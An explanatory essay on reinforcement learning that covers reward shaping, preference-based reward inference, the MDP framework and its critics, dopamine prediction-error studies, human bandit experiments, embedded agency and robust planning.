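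Even a reward for progress towards a goal can favour never reaching it. Suppose a robot three steps from a door gets 1 for each step towards it, nothing for a step away, and a further 2 for reaching it, which ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the door returns 4.3, while stepping forwards and backwards for ever returns 5.3. Abel and Ho describe a classic remedy, due to Andrew Ng and others, that bases the bonus on the change in some measure of progress, so that moving away loses as much as moving closer gains, apart from discounting. Such a bonus never changes which policy is optimal.

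Designers can also infer a reward from comparisons between outcomes. The method in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features and uses each comparison to rule out some of the weights. Suppose the reward is profit minus $w$ times the number of defects. If a manager prefers a profit of 10 with 2 defects to a profit of 14 with 4, $w$ must be above 2. If she also prefers a profit of 20 with 5 defects to a profit of 12 with 3, $w$ must be below 4.

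This works only if the features can express the goal. Suppose the features record only which setting each shift uses, and a manager wants the settings to match. She will prefer AA to AB, which implies that A is better at night, but she will also prefer BB to BA, which implies that B is better at night. No weights fit both answers. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard assumption that *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also uses, treats answers as partly random, with a 73% chance of preferring a run whose return is higher by 1. Fitted to an equal number of each of her answers, it would give both settings the same weight and predict a 50% chance of either answer, even though her preferences are consistent.

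## Why is this the standard setting for studying learned choice?

Most research on learned choice begins by writing down a reward and a bandit, an MDP or a POMDP, even though some reasonable goals don't fit a sum of rewards. One attraction of this approach is that it covers many kinds of problems. Tec and colleagues list Atari games, chess, Go, robot control and driving among the problems people have put in this form, and they add deciding when to stop a clinical trial.

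Putting problems in a common form lets people reuse algorithms. A simulator only has to start an episode and, after each action, return an observation and a reward. Any learning program that relies on just those two operations can run on it. This is a better reason for the setting to be standard than the range of problems it covers, because any process becomes Markov if the state holds the whole history.

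Tec and colleagues tried this on a small simulated drug trial. An investigator must decide which of two response rates the drug has. The penalty is 1 for each new group of patients and 100 for reporting the wrong rate. They solved the problem by working backwards through 1,000 simulated trials of up to 50 steps, and also with DQN, the Atari algorithm, from a standard software package. DQN usually found the better stopping rule, but it used 2 million simulated steps, at least 40 times as many as the backward method, and further training sometimes made its rule worse again. DQN worked well here even though it wasn't designed for trials, but it needed more data than an investigator could collect from real patients.

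Bellman's equation is the source of many of these reusable algorithms, but it isn't always the best place to start. Powell describes experiments on when a battery owner should buy and sell electricity. They compared four kinds of policy:

- a direct formula, such as selling above a certain price
- an optimisation with adjustable safety margins
- an approximate value function
- a simulation of the next few periods

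Each kind of method can work best, depending on the data. Powell complains that researchers tend to pick a method and then shape the problem to suit it.

Regret and sample bounds also let researchers compare algorithms on a common scale. These comparisons are more reliable for guarantees than for performance, because an algorithm such as UCB1 may do much better than its guarantee.

### From backgammon to deployed systems

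The approach became famous mainly through games. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned by temporal differences. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen in 2013, a program combining learned networks with search reached the top level at Go in 2016, and by 2018 a single algorithm had mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Games suit this kind of learning unusually well because the rules provide an exact simulator, the result provides the reward, and the program can start again as often as needed.

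In 2025 and 2026, developers were using the same kind of training on language models that solve problems and operate tools, and online shops were using contextual bandits to arrange their pages. Many deployed systems still follow the pattern of the games, in which an agent searches for a good policy and then stops learning. *Position* (2026) objects that the conditions behind this pattern rarely hold after deployment, because the odds change and the agent can't reset the world or return to an earlier state.

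### Control theory and experimental design

Two older fields study much the same decisions but assume that the decision maker knows more:

| | What the decision maker knows at the start | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | The equations that govern the system, often without randomness | Solve them for the best control |
| Bayesian sequential design | A statistical model with some unknown parameters, and a prior over them | Plan backwards through simulated data |
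| Reinforcement learning | Possibly nothing except which actions are available | Try actions, in reality or in a simulator |

All three use versions of Bellman's recursion. *The communities of sequential decision problems* traces the control theory version of this equation to Hamilton and Jacobi in the 1800s. In the late 1950s, Bellman and Rudolf Kalman found an exact solution to it for linear systems with quadratic costs, so an engineer with such a system has no reason to learn by trial and error. By the 1990s, control engineers who approximated the equation for harder systems were holding joint workshops with reinforcement learning researchers.

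Bayesian design differs from reinforcement learning most in how it treats exploration. Its ideal decision maker never needs to randomise, because an optimal plan already includes every experiment worth doing. Reinforcement learning agents randomise partly because they can't compute that plan. Tec and colleagues point out that trials randomise for another reason, to show that the treatment caused the difference in outcomes.

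The Bayesian approach makes it easier to build in what the investigator already knows, such as how early responses predict later ones. Reinforcement learning handles much larger problems, which probably explains its wider use better than any advantage in principle, since the two approaches have the same optimal policy when given the same prior and utility.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Temporal-difference learning is also a leading theory of how animals learn about rewards. Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and ignore discounting. At first the juice is unexpected, so when it arrives the temporal-difference error is 1. After learning, the tone raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the tone. The juice then causes no error, but if it fails to come, the error is −1.

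In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in this pattern. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of recorded neurons that did so at 55% to 80%. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the food causes no prediction error. Steinberg and colleagues found that rats do learn about the light if researchers stimulate their dopamine neurons.

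Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the part of the brain that does the subtraction. Some neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, behave roughly like a value estimate. In untrained mice, they used light to activate these neurons in seven patterns. Dopamine rose when the activity began and dropped when it ended. While the activity was steady, dopamine stayed below its normal level, as discounting predicts. If the value stays at 10 with no reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

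A model with this form explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. Its discount factor was 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate of 0.56 but far from another of about 0.9. The evidence for learning was weaker. When bursts of artificial dopamine served as the reward, the mice developed a dopamine response to the cue, but it was only about 5% as large as their response to unexpected water.

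The speed of learning provides evidence against the standard theory. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone predicts sugar water. With 60 seconds between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average. With 600 seconds, they needed 8.8, so both groups learned in about an hour and a half. A temporal-difference model with a fixed step size would predict roughly the same number of trials for both. Mice that had the short gaps but only six trials a day learned no faster per trial, which rules out the number of trials per day as the explanation. The pattern did not fully hold with an hour between trials, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

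Burke and colleagues favour their own model, ANCCR, which updates at each reward based on the cues that preceded it. On a measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 347.2, against 445.5 for the ordinary temporal-difference model. But a temporal-difference model whose step size grew with the time between rewards scored 352.7. This modified model still learned too slowly at long gaps and got the final dopamine responses wrong. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence against a fixed amount of learning per trial than against prediction errors.

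Researchers also disagree about whether animals learn forwards from cues to rewards or backwards from rewards to cues. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned association less when they follow another cue than when they come without one, and argued that animals learn forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as similar, so a reward after either cue would help preserve the association.

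Other results suggest that dopamine does more than update one value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The cues became associated with the events that followed, without gaining value of their own. This looks more like learning a model of the environment. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found different discounting in different parts of the rat striatum, so a single $\gamma$ can't describe the whole system. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it.

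### How people play bandits

Psychologists use bandits to study how people explore. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose among four options over 150 rounds. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and its reward drifted over time. They then fitted models to some participants' choices and used them to predict the choices of others.

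| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Best hand-built version of Q-learning | 60.6% |
| The same structure, with neural networks in place of its formulas | 60.8% |
| Updates that also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network | 68.3% |

Adding memory to the model improved its predictions of people's choices, while better formulas for updating a single value per option barely helped. For example, people were more likely to repeat a choice if its reward had just risen. A model that keeps only a running average does the opposite. Its average is higher after rewards of 80 and then 60 than after 40 and then 60, so it is more likely to repeat the choice whose reward fell.

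This is strong evidence against simple Q-learning as a description of how people choose, but not against the wider framework. When payoffs drift without the agent seeing the change, the task is a POMDP, and a good agent has to remember more than the average payoff of each option. It should at least also track how long ago it last tried each one.

*Sequential Decision-Making Under Stochastic Uncertainty*, a set of research notes, calls it "staggeringly unlikely" that most people act optimally in problems this hard. In another drifting bandit task, described in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, people earned about as much as recurrent networks but switched options more often.

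### Objections that a larger state can answer

Powell's main complaint about the usual definition of an MDP is that it hides how information arrives. In his battery example, tomorrow's charge is today's charge plus whatever the owner buys, and tomorrow's price is whatever the grid reports. With 100 charge levels and 100 prices there are 10,000 states, so writing these two rules as a transition table takes 100 million entries for each action. A reader couldn't tell from that table that the price is the only thing the owner has to wait to learn.

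The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent once someone specifies the probability of each price change, so the objection is to how people model problems, not to what an MDP can represent. Powell is right that the standard definition includes no guidance on what to put in the state. He would include everything needed to model the system from the current time onward, which makes a proper state Markov by definition. He adds that a model of any real application may still leave something out.

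In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object that the field treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They would rather study agents that adapt endlessly. *Position* uses a 2023 definition of *continual reinforcement learning*, which covers problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

Suppose one factory machine completes 90% of its orders and the other 50%, and each day there is a 1% chance that they swap rates. A manager who settles on one machine completes 70% of orders in the long run. One who changes machines after every two failures in a row completes 86%. She keeps switching machines, but always by the same rule. If the hidden state includes which machine is currently better, this is an ordinary POMDP, and its optimal policy is a fixed rule for using the history. Whether she is adapting forever or has found a solution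 therefore depends partly on whether "policy" means her current choice of machine or her rule for changing it.

Abel and colleagues also ask whether regret still makes sense without a final solution. It does here, but every agent's regret grows in proportion to time, because it takes time to notice each swap. This manager loses 0.04 orders a day for ever compared with someone who always knows the better machine. Agents are therefore best compared by how much they lose per day.

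### Agents smaller than their world

Enlarging the state doesn't help if the agent can't store it. For example, an exact belief about 40 machines that can damage one another would need about a trillion probabilities. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis*, which holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The paper contrasts this with the view that large networks trained on enough data converge on a shared, accurate representation of the world. If that view is right, good simulators might be enough to prepare an agent for reality.

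More computing power can't remove the limit entirely if the agent is part of its environment. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. The agent therefore can't include the true world among the models it considers, so guarantees that assume it does no longer apply. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) proves that an agent running as a program inside a universal computer is equivalent to an agent acting in a POMDP with infinitely many states. A POMDP can therefore describe an embedded agent's situation, but the optimal policy is of little use to an agent that can't compute it.

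This strengthens another of Abel and colleagues' objections, that the field has standard models of environments but none of agents. An MDP doesn't specify how much memory or computing time the agent has. This lets researchers compare a lookup table and a neural network on the same problem. But two agents with different limits may need quite different policies, and the best policy for an unlimited agent doesn't show which of them is well designed.

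*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which someone could in principle recover from its policy. This shows that theorems about agents can come from studying the tasks they perform, though it doesn't provide a standard model of an agent.

### Unknown odds and other players

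An agent can treat unknown odds as part of a hidden state only if it has a prior for them. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg. Without further information, we can't say how probable each weight is.

A *robust MDP* replaces each set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones and plans for the worst:

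$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This keeps Bellman's recursion but changes the goal. Suppose the manager knows only that a good machine's daily chance of wear is between 0.1 and 0.6. Starting from a worn machine, with $\gamma = 0.9$, never repairing returns 40. Repairing whenever the machine is worn returns 37.7 if the chance is 0.6 and 64.4 if it is 0.2, as in the earlier examples. The robust plan is never to repair, which returns 2.3 more in the worst case but 24.4 less if the chance is 0.2.

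Badings and colleagues note that robust planning takes polynomial time if each range is convex and the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. Assuming independence can make the plan too cautious. If the heat in the factory affects wear in every state, the planner may prepare for a hot day in one state and a cold day in another, which could never occur together. An agent that can learn as it goes can instead minimise regret without assigning probabilities, as Exp3 does in the bandit problem.

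Other people create a different difficulty, because their behaviour may depend on the agent's policy. The agent can treat a competitor who follows a fixed rule as part of the environment, and if the competitor learns in a known way, the state can include what the competitor has learned so far. But suppose a guard can check one of two doors each night, and a thief works out the guard's habits. A guard who always checks the same door never catches the thief, while one who tosses a coin catches him half the time. The guard has no fixed transition probabilities to plan with, because the thief's choice depends on how the guard chooses.

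A *stochastic game* handles this by giving each player a policy. Badings and colleagues describe robust MDPs as a special case in which an opponent picks the probabilities. Stochastic games in which the players also have hidden information can model problems in cybersecurity and air-traffic control, but realistic cases remain largely intractable. Backgammon and Go are easier in this respect because both players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss. A program can therefore learn a great deal by playing against itself.
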